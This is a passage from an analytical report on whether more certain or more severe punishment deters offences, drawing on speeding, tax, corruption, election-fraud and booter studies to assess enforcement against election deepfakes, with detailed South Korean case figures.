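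Harsher penalties deter slightly, but the effect is detectable only in large samples. Goncalves and Mello also found that officers tended to give harsh fines to the drivers most likely to reoffend, who responded less to them than the drivers officers usually treated leniently would have.

Both studies concern people who have already received a ticket. For general deterrence, *Bunching on the Autobahn?* (Traxler, Westermaier and Wohlschlegel, 2017) uses more than 150,000 speeding tickets from German motorways, where fines rise in steps. If drivers respond to the size of the fine, unusually many should drive just below a step. At the steps 25 and 30 km/h over the limit, there were roughly 36% and 42% more drivers at or just under the threshold than a smooth distribution would predict. There was no such clustering at steps 40 km/h or more over the limit. People who drive that fast either like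 speeding enough to accept the higher fine or don't expect to be caught.

In February 2009, Germany raised its fines for driving more than 20 km/h over the limit by roughly half. The share of vehicles going that fast then fell by about a quarter, from 3.0% to 2.3%. This is probably the best evidence for severity in the traffic research. It is a simple before-and-after comparison, though the result held when Traxler and colleagues matched the speed checks for time, weather and road. However, in their 2013 survey of about 1,000 people with a driving licence, respondents knew the speeds at which fines step up, but the amounts they gave were closer to the old fines than to the new ones. Drivers who had not noticed the increase can hardly have slowed down because of it.

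The same data give a rough idea of the effect of certainty. At the times and places where speed checks were most predictable, 1.09% of vehicles were more than 20 km/h over the limit, compared with 1.41% where checks were least predictable. The rate was 23% lower, about the same as the drop after the fine increase. The study does not show which effect is stronger per unit of change, because it does not convert predictability into drivers' estimates of the risk of being caught.

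Ferro (2026), in *Behavioral responses to fines*, adds a warning from Bogotá, where a speeding ticket costs about half the monthly minimum wage. As in Říčany, the real threshold for a ticket was secret, which allowed a comparison of drivers just above and just below it. A ticket cut the chance of being caught again for moderate speeding within six months by 77%, but it had no detectable effect on crashes across the city. Bogotá's cameras are clearly marked, and Ferro uses crashes as an indicator of how people drive away from them.

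Ferro then split the sample by the market value of the vehicle. Owners of more expensive vehicles sped less after a ticket and had fewer crashes. Owners of cheaper ones showed no significant change in speeding, and their crashes went up. Ferro's explanation is that a fixed fine feels unfair to people for whom it is a large sum, and that they can refuse to change where enforcement is thin. The result deserves some caution because vehicle price is related to other factors, such as where and how much somebody drives. The estimates are also too imprecise to take literally, since the estimated fall in crashes among more expensive vehicles (3.9 percentage points) is larger than the share of comparable unticketed vehicles that crashed at all (1.5%). Still, a resented penalty could plausibly backfire when a private citizen is fined several months' pay over a video that many people would consider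 harmless.

### Objections to the certainty principle

Reviewers widely agree that certain punishment deters more than severe punishment, but much of this agreement comes from one careful reading of the literature, repeated in several reviews. Durlauf and Nagin find little evidence that heavier punishment deters strongly and very substantial evidence that more certain punishment does. The National Institute of Justice says the same, and Tyler cites Nagin for it. Three weaknesses in the literature also make the evidence for certainty look stronger than it is.

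The older studies do not identify the effect of either certainty or severity well, but setting them aside, as Nagin does, removes evidence in favour of severity as well as evidence against it. The remaining evidence on severity comes from a handful of studies, most of them from the United States, where sentences are exceptionally long.

A more serious problem is that researchers have mostly tested severity by adding years to already long sentences, where Nagin's own curve predicts almost no response, and have seldom tested it where penalties start out trivial. The evidence from low starting points (the New Jersey jail threat and the fines in Florida and Germany) tends to show an effect. The exception is Říčany, where the estimate was imprecise. Raising a fine from $2,500 to $100,000 is quite unlike California's three-strikes law, so the usual summary that severity doesn't work isn't a good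 guide to it.

Finally, few studies vary both certainty and severity in the same setting and by comparable amounts. Some crime programmes have deliberately combined the two. Boston's Operation Ceasefire called gang members to meetings and told them that any serious violence would lead to every available penalty for the whole group. Early evaluations of such programmes often found very large effects, and later ones found much smaller effects. The programmes changed so many things at once that nobody can tell which changes were responsible.

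Across studies, the difference between the effects of certainty and severity looks smaller than is often claimed. Doubling patrols at a hot spot cut crime calls by 6% to 13%, while doubling a fine in Florida would cut repeat speeding by about 13%. These figures cover different offences and different kinds of deterrence, and doubling patrols does not necessarily double the chance of arrest. The higher cost of certainty is easy to justify when the alternative is long prison sentences, which are also expensive, but harder to justify when the alternative is small fines.

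### Where the principle has held up

The evidence for certainty is strongest for offences that people commit often. A ticketed car in Říčany passed the cameras 84 times on average during the study, so its driver had many chances to respond to a ticket. Street criminals also offend repeatedly, and their friends tell them who gets arrested. But a consultant may make one deceptive robocall in a two-year election cycle, and a candidate may never run again. They have to judge the risk from other people's cases, which are few so far.

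The evidence that certainty deters is also strongest where enforcement is visible. The hot-spot officers wore uniforms, and drivers on the commuter roads around Říčany could see the cameras. Election enforcement happens in offices, and most voters and would-be offenders learn of it only when a case makes the news.

The offenders in these studies were easy for the authorities to reach. Towns used number plates recorded by speed cameras to find and fine vehicle owners, and the New Jersey probationers already had officers supervising them. American candidates and consultants are similarly easy to reach, and campaign ads often carry a name. An anonymous account that posts a cloned voice has no equivalent of a number plate, and if its owner is in Tehran, even identifying them may not lead to a penalty. The patrol and speed camera studies therefore provide little evidence of what extra enforcement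 would achieve against such offenders.

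## Evidence from regulators, election monitoring and online policing

Election deception takes more planning than speeding or street robbery, which one person usually decides to commit on the spot. It also often involves an organisation and can leave invoices, emails and upload records. Tax evasion, municipal corruption, ballot fraud and the sale of cyberattacks are closer to it in these respects, and researchers have measured how offenders in all four areas respond to enforcement. Most of the measures they studied raised the chance of being caught without changing the penalty.

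### Tax evasion and third-party records

*Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) analysed an experiment on more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves, so the researchers could separate the effect of a past audit from that of a threatened one.

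Tax evasion in Denmark was close to zero on income that employers, banks and other third parties had already reported to the tax authority, but substantial on income that only the taxpayer reported. Past audits and threatening letters both led people to declare more self-reported income. Neither changed how much they declared of the income that third parties reported, where there was almost no evasion left to prevent. Most Danes apparently complied more because they could not hide their income than because they were unusually honest. More audits are therefore most useful where no third party keeps a record.

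### Audits of local politicians

In 2003 Brazil's federal comptroller, the CGU, began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. Auditors spent a week or two in each place, and their reports went to prosecutors, the local legislature and the press. A mayor convicted of corruption could get one to eight years in prison, lose office and pay a fine.

In May 2009 the CGU added an experiment to the lottery, drawing 120 municipalities at random and telling their mayors by letter that auditors would visit 30 of them a year later. This raised their annual audit risk to 25%, against about 5% elsewhere, while the penalties stayed the same. Zamboni and Litschig, who designed the trial with the agency, compared the audit findings in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (2018). At ordinary audit risk, about 32% of purchasing processes showed evidence of corruption,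 such as a faked tender or a contract steered to a favoured firm. In the high-risk group the share was about 15 percentage points lower, with a margin of error from 5 to 25 points. Most of the fall came from purchases where officials could restrict who was allowed to bid.

Some officials may have hidden their corruption better, but Zamboni and Litschig still found a substantial fall when they counted only irregularities that are hard to conceal, such as using a restricted tender for a purchase too large for one. They could not rule out that corruption moved into state or local funds, which the CGU does not audit, or into later years.

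The same rise in audit risk had no detectable effect on health services. In both groups, about half of households said that a community health worker visited them less often than the required once a month. The estimate is imprecise and could hide a change of about 20 percentage points in either direction. Still, health workers had two reasons to respond less than purchasing officials. They can lose their jobs for neglect but face no fine or prison. Neglect is also hard to prove, because health workers can dispute what patients tell the auditors, whereas purchasing officials must document every step. The auditors also checked a cash benefit for poor families, and most families were already following the rules. Neighbours and programme staff can easily see how many children a family has, so an audit added little to the chance of being caught.

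The contrast between purchasing and health care is what one would expect if the probabilities of each step towards a sanction multiply. If half of the offences auditors uncover lead to a sanction, raising audit risk from 5% to 25% raises the certainty of a sanction from 2.5% to 12.5%. If only one in fifty does, the same extra audits raise it from 0.1% to 0.5%, which hardly anyone would notice.

Past audits also reduced later corruption. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) compares municipalities that auditors had visited before with those they were visiting for the first time. The lottery decided which places had a past audit, so chance alone should account for any other difference between the groups. Corruption was about 8% lower in the places with a past audit, which were also 20% more likely to see later legal action. Avis and colleagues estimate that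 mayors' fear of legal consequences explains 72% of the reduction. Mismanagement did not fall. That fits the Brazilian evidence on prosecution, since a mayor's chance of conviction rises with the number of corrupt acts that auditors find but not with the number of cases of mismanagement.

Other mayors learned from these cases. In municipalities with local media, each additional audited neighbour lowered corruption by 7.5%, almost as much as an audit of the municipality itself. This is general deterrence, which the speeding-ticket studies in Říčany and Florida could not measure.

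Even when an audit is certain, most of the corruption can remain. Avis and colleagues cite Benjamin Olken's trial on village road projects in Indonesia, where about 24% of reported spending was missing. Telling villages that an audit was certain, when the usual chance was 4%, reduced this by 8 percentage points, or a third. That was a far larger increase in audit risk than in Brazil. Someone must still act on an audit's findings for theft to be punished.

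### Photographed vote tallies in Afghanistan

The experiment closest to election manipulation took place during Afghanistan's parliamentary election of September 2010. Officials committed much of the fraud there after the count, by changing totals while adding up results from the polling centres. Callen and Long (2015), in *Institutional Corruption and Election Fraud*, had staff photograph the results forms at polling centres and compared them with the totals the authorities later published. They found differences at 78% of the locations they could check.

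On election day, research staff delivered a letter to the managers of 238 polling centres, chosen at random from 471, announcing that researchers would photograph the results form the next day and look for discrepancies. Managers at the other centres did not know about the photographs. Candidates' representatives stole or damaged election materials at 8.1% of the centres that received a letter, compared with 18.9% of the others. The letter reduced votes for politically powerful candidates by about a quarter, from about 21 per polling station to about 15, which suggests that officials added fewer false votes.

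The evidence from the photographs is weaker. Staff obtained pictures of only 20% of the forms at centres with a letter and 15% at the others. After adjusting for this difference, Callen and Long estimated that the letter reduced altered votes by between 9 and 17 per polling station for candidates with ties to the officials who added up the totals, but the margin of error includes zero. They also worked only in provincial capitals with the best security ratings, and fraud in contested rural areas may respond differently.

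Criminal punishment was unlikely, and Callen and Long knew of no candidate who received any. But a complaints commission cancelled about a quarter of the ballots, and 30 seats changed hands as a result, so candidates had good reason to expect fraud to fail if somebody documented it. The letters may therefore have worked partly through deterrence by denial, by making fraud less likely to succeed.

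Fraud did not move to neighbouring polling centres. Powerful candidates lost about seven further votes at centres within a kilometre of one that had received a letter. Fraud may have changed form, though. The American Prospect quoted a Slate article which claimed that determined candidates turned to other kinds of cheating, but this was a journalist's remark and nobody measured the shift.

### Police action against online attack services

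"Booters" are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim's internet connection with traffic until it fails. Customers need little skill and pay ten or twenty dollars for a month of attacks, often to knock an opponent out of an online game. Police believe many customers are minors. Like anonymous deepfakes, the attacks are cheap and hard to trace, and the people who order them do not usually think of themselves as criminals.

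In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues modelled weekly attack numbers from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for seasonal variation and the rising trend, then looked for events that coincided with unusual drops.

News of sentences had no consistent effect on attacks. They fell by 24% for three weeks after a British court gave a 19-year-old a suspended sentence for his part in one booter. They fell by 40% for eight weeks after an American court sentenced one of the men behind Mirai, a network of hijacked devices, to home confinement and $8.6 million in restitution. That drop varied widely between countries, and other police actions happened at about the same time. No significant drop followed the two-year sentence that another British teenager received in April 2017, although it was the longest of these prison terms and the only one that sent the offender to custody.

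Closing booters had clearer effects. In April 2018 police shut down Webstresser, the largest at the time, and arrested its alleged administrators. Attacks worldwide fell by 21% for three weeks, but attacks on Dutch targets more than doubled, probably in revenge against the Dutch police who had led the operation. In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 booter domains and announced three arrests, and attacks stayed about a third below the expected level for ten weeks. When a large hacker forum closed the section where booters advertised, attacks fell by 30% for 13 weeks. That closure involved no punishment, as the forum's owner acted after a telephone call with an FBI agent.

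These figures need caution because Collier and colleagues identified the drops first and then looked for explanations, so something else may have caused some of them. The effects of overlapping events also can't be separated. An international operation against booter customers led to 34 arrests in December 2016, but it fell within the 13 weeks after the forum closure, so nobody can tell whether the arrests had any additional effect.

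The cheapest measure, at a few thousand pounds, was a series of Google ads that Britain's National Crime Agency ran from late December 2017 to June 2018. The ads told people who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while those on American targets kept rising, but growth resumed within months of the campaign's end. Collier and colleagues doubt that the ads worked by making people weigh a risk, as deterrence is usually understood. Booter users tell each other that the attacks do little harm and are more or less legal, and the ads contradicted that belief. Police elsewhere in Europe later tried similar ads, with mixed results.

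A much larger operation did not have longer-lasting effects. In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to the 48 largest booters, and police in the United States and Britain arrested seven people. Police seized another 13 domains in May 2023. They also ran fake booters that displayed a warning to anyone who registered, and visited some of these people in person. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that over half of the sites seized in the first wave came back, typically within a day, and all of those seized in the second came back, typically within two days. The returning sites had lost 80% to 90% of their visitors, but customers evidently found other ways to buy attacks. Attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40% after the first wave and hardly at all after the second, and the effect lasted about six weeks at most. Discussions on forums and chat channels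 suggested that users felt less safe and that some operators had quit, so perceived risk can apparently rise without a lasting fall in offences.

### Which part of the penalty changed

| Setting | What changed | Certainty or severity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish taxpayers (Kleven and colleagues) | Past audits, and letters threatening an audit | Certainty | More self-reported income, no change in third-party-reported income |
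| Brazilian purchasing (Zamboni and Litschig) | Annual audit risk, from about 5% to 25% | Certainty | Corrupt purchases down about 15 points from 32% |
| Brazilian mayors (Avis and colleagues) | A past audit | Perceived certainty, and possibly perceived severity | 8% less corruption |
| Afghan polling centres (Callen and Long) | Announced photographs of results | Certainty of detection | Theft and damage of materials down from 18.9% to 8.1% of centres |
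| Booter sentences (Collier and colleagues) | News of convictions and punishments | Both, as the public perceived them | No consistent effect |
| Booter takedowns (Collier and colleagues; Vu and colleagues) | Seized sites, with arrests | Certainty, plus denial | 20% to 40% fewer attacks, for 3 to 10 weeks |
| British warning ads (Collier and colleagues) | Knowledge that attacks are illegal | Perceived certainty, if anything | Growth stopped during the campaign |

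None of these researchers randomly varied a penalty. The booter sentences come closest to a test of severity, but someone who reads that a teenager got two years learns both that police catch booter operators and how courts punish them. The contrast between purchasing officials and health workers in Brazil suggests that extra audits do little when the penalty is light, but health workers' offences were also harder to prove, which could also explain the difference.

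The only comparison of equal changes in certainty and severity is a simulation. From their estimates of how mayors behave, Avis and colleagues calculated that raising the legal costs of corruption by 10% would reduce it by about 9.8%. Raising the probability of an audit by 10% would reduce it by 9.3% among mayors in their second and last term and by 14.6% among first-term mayors. Certainty therefore matters about as much as severity for politicians who cannot run again, and more for those who can, presumably because voters also punish what auditors uncover. The model assumes that mayors weigh expected costs, which would tend to make certainty and severity look similar. The simulation still helps balance the prison studies, because corrupt mayors, like candidates, plan ahead and have careers to lose.

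### What carries over to election deepfakes

A deepfake in a paid ad is similar to wages in the Danish tax experiment, because a broadcaster or platform has a record of who bought the ad. The campaign has little hope of hiding its role, and investigators can concentrate on whether the ad breaks the law. An anonymous upload is more like cash income that only the recipient knows about. Extra investigation could change behaviour more in these cases, but only if it identifies the uploaders, whereas the Danish authorities already knew who every taxpayer was.

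The Brazilian results suggest that the wording of a law can matter as much as the number of investigators. In Brazil, once someone has established that an ad is AI-made, anyone can see whether its label is missing. Maryland's prosecutors must also prove a state of mind and harm, so their position is closer to that of the auditors who could not prove that a health worker had stayed at home. More investigators in Maryland would find more deepfakes but might not secure more convictions.

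General deterrence also needs cases for people to hear about. Brazil had carried out 2,241 audits by February 2015, so mayors with local media could learn from many neighbouring municipalities. Election-deepfake cases are much rarer, and publicity alone does not make up for this. When Avis and colleagues simulated telling every municipality about neighbouring audits, they found only a modest effect, because some mayors would have learned that the risk was higher than they had thought and others that it was lower. A South Korean who compared the thousands of deletion requests before the June 2026 local elections with the two criminal complaints might reasonably conclude that the risk of prosecution was low.

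The Afghan letters reached the right people in time because fraud happened at known places on a known day. Nobody can write to every person who might clone a candidate's voice, but an election authority knows which campaigns have registered. It could announce before the vote that it will check a random sample of their ads for undisclosed use of AI. This would make penalties more certain for campaigns and their consultants at little cost, without longer sentences or a way to unmask anonymous accounts.

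Warnings like the British ads would suit people who do not know they are breaking the law, such as a South Korean voter who posts a favourite candidate's cloned voice. They would do less to deter a consultant or a congressman with lawyers. Takedowns would probably transfer least well to election deepfakes. Booters had to advertise to find customers, which gave the police something to seize, whereas anyone can make a deepfake with general-purpose software. But a drop of only six weeks, though disappointing in the booter market, would cover the last stretch of an election campaign.

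### Testing deepfake laws directly

None of these studies tested an election-deepfake law, so they apply to such laws only by analogy. A direct test would need a count of offences that does not depend on how hard the authorities look. Collier and colleagues had such a count, because decoy servers recorded attacks whether or not the police acted. South Korea's deletion requests do not provide one, because their number rises both when people post more fakes and when the election commission searches more thoroughly.

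American political ads offer a better starting point because researchers already track them. They could compare the share of AI-made ads without a label in states with and without a disclosure law. The Wesleyan Media Project's national figure, about seven in ten, does not allow this comparison because it combines the two groups. Even a proper comparison would be hard to interpret, because states did not adopt these laws at random, most adopted them within a short period when the tools were improving quickly, and a video made in one state reaches voters in the others.

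A lottery like Brazil's would avoid most of these problems. An election authority could pick districts at random, tell the campaigns there that it will check their ads, and afterwards check the ads in every district. The difference between the warned districts and the others would measure how much campaigns respond to a higher chance of being caught. If the authority also announced a higher fine in some randomly chosen districts, the trial would measure the response to severity too. The trial would not cover anonymous accounts, because nobody can assign their fakes to a district or a campaign.

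## How likely an election deepfake is to be punished

The certainty of punishment is the product of the probabilities of each step towards it, so a low probability at any one step keeps the overall probability low. Suppose, for illustration, that people recognise half of all election deepfakes as fake, investigators identify who made 40% of those, an authority or an injured candidate pursues 30% of the identified makers, and half of these cases end in a finding against the maker. The chance of a sanction is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 3%.

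Doubling any of the four numbers doubles the result to 6%, but the links differ in how far they can still rise.

| Link | Starting value | Chance of a sanction if the link gains ten points | Chance of a sanction if the link is perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 50% | 3.6% | 6% |
| Attribution | 40% | 3.75% | 7.5% |
| Pursuit | 30% | 4% | 10% |
| Liability | 50% | 3.6% | 6% |

Adding ten percentage points to the probability of one step raises the overall chance of punishment most when that step is the least likely one. Whether the improvement is worth making there depends on its cost, and raising the chance of attribution by one point may cost far more than raising the chance of pursuit by the same amount. No single improvement would bring the overall chance near 30%, the rough level below which Paternoster thought a risk hardly affects behaviour. A government aiming for 30% would have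 to improve several steps together.

The chance of a sanction also varies widely around the average. A candidate who posts a fake under their own name is already detected and identified, so only pursuit and liability remain, and the chance of a sanction is 15%. If investigators can identify only one anonymous poster in ten, the chance for anonymous posters is 0.75%, one-twentieth of the candidate's.

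In practice the links also affect each other. An office that finds twice as many fakes with the same number of investigators will pursue a smaller share of them, and the extra fakes are probably harder to trace. Something similar may have happened in South Korea. Between the local elections of 2022 and 2026, the number of suspects in election cases of all kinds rose by 77.5% to 6,729, but indictments rose by only 34.5%, so the share of suspects indicted fell from 38.2% to 28.9%, according to *6·3 지선 선거사범 1947명 기소...당선자 138명* (윤, 2026). Investigators may have been overstretched, or weak complaints may have increased.

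### Noticing a fake and recognising it

South Korea is the most useful case for estimating the likelihood of punishment, because its authorities count deletion requests, suspects and referrals to prosecutors. The National Election Commission asked for 388 deepfakes to be deleted during the 2024 general election and 10,510 during the 2025 presidential election, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Authorities vow 'strict punishment' for the creation, spread of AI deepfake videos*. Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations* reports that the count for the 2026 local elections had reached 10,319 by 27 May, a week before the vote. At the previous week's pace of about 210 a day, it would have ended near 11,800.

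Part of the 27-fold jump between 2024 and 2025 probably reflects a more thorough search, since the rules were only a few months old in 2024.

An election official quoted in *Deepfakes, real votes* admitted that staff have limited ability to find material shared in closed spaces, such as group chats on the messaging app KakaoTalk. Unless a member of the group reports a fake there, the chance of detection is close to zero, and the later steps toward punishment are irrelevant. Fake phone calls may also escape detection. Of the 32 deepfake cases that police had counted by election day, 16 involved video, 15 involved images and only one involved a voice, according to Asia Business Daily's *From Deepfakes to Assault*. Perhaps few Koreans cloned voices, but fake calls may also be reported less often because they leave no public post.

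After staff notice a suspicious video, they must still determine whether it is fake. The election official said that they increasingly depend on a detection program because they often cannot tell fakes from real footage by eye. In March 2026 the interior ministry announced a detector that it had developed with the National Forensic Service. It examines the overall flow of a video and looks for traces of manipulation in areas such as the face. *Over 10,000 'AI·deepfake illegal election materials' proliferated during the presidential election* (Ahn, 2026) reports that the detector was about 92% accurate in the ministry's own validation. Detectors tend to do worse on material from a live campaign, since new generators keep appearing and copies lose quality as people share them.

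Even if a detector really is 92% accurate, the share of its flags that are correct depends on how common fakes are among the clips it checks. Suppose it correctly identifies 92% of fakes and 92% of genuine clips, and staff run it on 10,000 clips, of which 100 are fake. It flags 92 fakes and 792 genuine clips, so only about one flagged clip in ten is fake. If staff instead check 10,000 clips that someone has already reported as suspicious, and half are fake, 92% of the flagged clips are fake. The detector is therefore good for checking complaints but poor for scanning a whole platform, and its result alone would be weak evidence in a criminal trial.

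Many fakes can be exposed without detection software because the person or organization depicted can deny them. Rebecca Cooke knew that she had never praised corruption, and a news magazine can confirm whom it put on its cover. Technical detection matters more for altered footage of ballot counting, which may not depict anyone who could deny it, and under South Korea's 90-day ban, where prosecutors have to show that AI was used.

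About seven in ten of the AI-made American ads that the Wesleyan Media Project found had no AI label, although labels were supposed to make such ads easy to recognize. Labels mostly identify advertisers who were willing to disclose their use of AI anyway. For other advertisers, a missing label becomes evidence only after someone shows by other means that the ad is AI-made.

### Finding the author

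A deletion request doesn't identify who made a post, but the platform's response gives some idea of how well an authority can deal with the company that holds the account details. Asia Business Daily's *Around 10,000 Illegal Online Election Posts Left in Plain Sight* reports commission data, obtained by a member of the National Assembly, on the four national elections from 2022 to 2025. Of the 251,379 posts the commission had flagged for breaking election law, 11,105 were still online. Roughly a tenth of the flagged posts on X, Facebook and Instagram had stayed up, compared with under 1% on the other sites, which were mostly Korean. Korean platforms took an average of 3.5 days to delete a post, and overseas platforms took 13.6 days.

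Most of these posts concerned opinion polls, and only 10,898 were deepfakes, so the rates for deepfakes may differ. A platform that is slow to delete posts may still answer requests for account details quickly. But Korean police probably found overseas companies no easier to deal with than the commission did. Before the 2026 vote, the acting prosecutor general promised to use forensic tools to find offenders, including those using servers abroad.

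A fake may be made by someone other than the person it benefits. In May 2026, thousands of people saw an image of a man who looked like Cho Kuk, a parliamentary candidate, carrying shopping bags through a traditional market. The image turned out to be AI-generated, and Cho's campaign denied making it. A flattering fake can come from the campaign, a fan, or an opponent hoping to embarrass the candidate, and it is impossible to tell which from the image alone.

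When a campaign hires someone to make a deepfake, the payments may reveal who made it. In August 2026, police in South Gyeongsang province sought arrest warrants for three former provincial officials and the head of a private company, all of whom had worked on a campaign for governor. Police suspected them of recruiting a video maker to produce deepfakes and of providing lodging and wages, according to 정 (2026), in *전 경남도 공무원 등 '선거법 위반' 구속영장*. Prosecutors later indicted 10 of the 12 people police had referred to them. Nine face charges over money paid or received for making promotional videos, and three, including some of the same people, over taking part in the campaign while they were public officials, according to 정 (2026), in *박완수 도지사 캠프 관계자 등 10명 재판 넘겨져*. The charges therefore rest largely on evidence of payments, which resembles the third-party records that kept Danish taxpayers honest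 and which does not exist when a partisan works unpaid.

Investigators can sometimes find private citizens too. In Taiwan, a man in his sixties posted a fabricated photograph on Facebook that showed a candidate for mayor of Taipei with a naked woman and drugs. The authorities identified the man after the candidate filed a complaint, but the case ended without a trial. Prosecutors treated it as aggravated defamation, deferred prosecution for two years and ordered him to attend ten classes on the law, according to 서울신문's *시장 후보가 나체 여성과 마약을?”…‘가짜 사진’ 퍼뜨린 60대男, 결국* (2026).

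### From suspect to verdict

South Korea assigned far more people to pursuing election offences in 2026 than in earlier elections. The election commission had run a 440-member team on false information and defamation since December 2025. In February the police set up teams at 279 stations, with 2,096 officers in total, to handle all election crime. This was the first election in which the police alone investigated such offences, after a change in criminal procedure.

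The final police figures came out on 4 December, a day after the six-month limit for bringing election charges expired. *경찰, 선거범죄 첫 전담에 8192명 수사…직전대비 101% 증가* (최, 2026) reports that police investigated 87 people over deepfakes and referred 26 to prosecutors, compared with 26 investigated and three referred in the 2025 presidential election. Referrals rose almost ninefold, while the number of deletion requests stayed roughly level.

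The new teams may well deserve the credit, but officers investigating in 2026 may also have had offenders who were easier to identify. Candidates and their staff are the easiest to identify, and local elections have thousands of candidates, compared with a handful in a presidential election. The extra enforcement did not visibly reduce the number of fakes, although people could hardly have known about most of the cases before the vote. Police had counted only 51 of the 87 deepfake suspects by election day and added the other 36 afterwards.

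South Korean police referred 30% of deepfake suspects to prosecutors, almost the same share as for election offences in general (31.5%). Once police have identified a suspect, a deepfake case seems about as likely to reach a prosecutor as a case of vote-buying or assault on a campaign worker. This suggests that most deepfake cases end before police identify a suspect.

Suspects may be harder to indict when the offence consists of speech. Police investigated 2,546 people for smear campaigning, the category that covers false statements about candidates, and prosecutors indicted 254, or one in ten. For bribery and illegal gifts, prosecutors indicted 515 out of 1,906, or more than one in four. These shares are approximate because the police and the prosecution may sort cases a little differently, but the difference is large. It makes sense, since a prosecutor can prove a cash payment more easily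 than a person's knowledge that a statement was false. The prosecution's totals do not show how many of the 26 deepfake suspects it indicted.

The police effort also gives a rough idea of cost. If all 2,096 officers worked full time from February until the deadline in December, they spent about 1,750 officer-years and referred 2,583 people, which is about eight months of one officer's work per referral. Deepfake cases that need forensic work probably take longer. Eight months' pay for a police officer is many times Louisiana's $2,500 fine for a cloned-voice call, so fines of that size would not cover the cost of imposing them, and the spending has to be justified by the offences it prevents.

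Convictions are the least documented stage of enforcement, but one case can be followed from the video to the fine. In February 2026 a man running for mayor of Nam District in Ulsan posted a video in the style of a news report, in which an AI-generated newsreader announced that *Time* magazine had selected him as the person to lead the district. The election commission filed a complaint on 9 February, the first under a rule that raises the penalty for election falsehoods spread by deepfake. He withdrew from the race two weeks later. In December the Ulsan District Court fined him 2 million won (about $1,400), according to 이 (2026), in *타임 표지에 예비후보 얼굴 합성했다가”…딥페이크 선거운동 첫 고발, 유죄 판결*.

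Each step toward punishment was easy in this case. The candidate posted the video himself, it was about him, and anyone could check the claim with the magazine. The complaint came within days, and the court found him guilty. The case is weak evidence of how likely an anonymous account is to be punished.

The fine was small compared with what the law allows. Manipulating videos to help elect or defeat a candidate carries a maximum of five years in prison or a fine of 30 million won, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. If that limit applied in Ulsan, the court imposed one-fifteenth of the maximum fine. The heavier fines of 10 to 50 million won are for violating the 90-day ban, which started only on 5 March. The penalty would have been heavier if he had stayed in the race and won, because a final fine of 1 million won or more cancels an election victory, as 김 (2026) notes in *당선자만 138명…6·3지선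 선거법 위반 혐의 1947명 ‘무더기 기소’*.

South Korea allows AI-made campaign material outside the 90-day period if it carries a label. In December 2025, a local election commission in North Gyeongsang province fined two people 5 million won each over missing labels. MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025) describes this as the first reported enforcement of the rules. Each fine was two and a half times what the Ulsan candidate paid for inventing an honour, although leaving out a label is a simpler offence.

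The commission imposed these fines itself, so no case had to go through the police, a prosecutor and a court. If this route raises the probabilities of pursuit and liability in the invented chain to 80% each, the chance of a sanction rises from 3% to 12.8%, with no improvement in detection or attribution. A 12.8% chance of a 5-million-won fine has the same expected value as a 3% chance of a fine of about 21 million won. The route works only for offences that are easy to establish, such as a missing label.

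### What the South Korean ratios can and cannot show

Deepfakes look practically unpunished on the figures to 20 May 2026. There had been 8,832 deletion requests and two criminal complaints, or one complaint for every 4,416 requests. Including one referral for investigation and 32 warnings, the commission had taken one formal step for every 252 requests.

The ratios exaggerate the leniency because they stop two weeks before the election, while cases take months to build, and because they leave out cases that reached the police by another route. The 87 suspects far outnumber the commission's two complaints. Some probably came from complaints after 20 May, but others must have been reported by candidates or members of the public, or identified by the police themselves. Police investigated one person for about every 119 of the 10,319 requests counted by 27 May and referred one for every 397.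 In 2025 the figures were one for every 404 and one for every 3,503.

The ratio of referrals to posts could also mislead a would-be offender, who cares about the chance per person and the chance for someone who behaves as they plan to. One person can post hundreds of clips, and nobody has published the number of distinct accounts behind the requests. If 1,000 people were responsible for the 2026 posts, 26 referrals would mean that 2.6% of them reached a prosecutor. With 5,000 people, the share would be 0.5%.

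The count also omits deepfakes that nobody found, which makes punishment look more likely than it is. If the commission saw only half of the deepfakes in circulation, the true chance of punishment is half the figure computed from its requests. That is a realistic possibility because some deepfakes circulate in private chats.

Finally, a deletion request is an official's opinion that a post broke the law. In December 2025, South Korea's Supreme Court ruled on requests that a local commission had sent to the operator of a women's website in April 2020, two days before a general election. 대법원's *정보 삭제 요청 처분 취소* (2025) finds that none of the three posts in question broke the rule the commission had cited, which bans insults based on sex or region in connection with a candidate. The judgment shows that some requests are wrong and that correcting them can take more than five years, but it does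 not concern deepfakes, and three posts are too few to estimate an error rate.

The formal steps are more informative than the requests, because a warning or a complaint normally requires an identified person. By 20 May the commission had taken 35 formal actions against deepfakes, of which only two (6%) were criminal complaints. For election offences of all kinds, 270 of 1,482 actions (18%) were criminal complaints by 31 May, according to Yang (2026) in *Election watchdog vows all-out enforcement push in final stretch of local elections*. The comparison is shaky with only 35 deepfake cases, but it fits the idea that many of the identified people were supporters whom the commission preferred to warn. The low share of complaints would then reflect a decision not to pursue people rather than a failure to identify them.

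### Who brings a case in the United States

American enforcement relies much more on the victim, because most state deepfake laws leave it to the depicted candidate to sue. Where local prosecutors enforce the law, as in Louisiana, they must handle deepfake cases alongside all the other crime in their district. A candidate depicted in a fake notices it quickly and has a strong motive to complain, so such fakes are more likely to be detected than those with no obvious target. But a lawsuit takes money and attention from a campaign in its last weeks and may bring the fake a larger audience.

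Candidates usually start with a cheaper step, such as a letter. Walker describes the letter to Van Orden and another that Jessica Bichler, a Democratic candidate for the North Carolina state senate, sent to the incumbent, Michael Lee, over his AI-generated ads in August 2026. The ads had been detected and attributed to Lee, but the chance of a penalty under a deepfake law was zero because North Carolina has no law against the use of AI in campaign ads.

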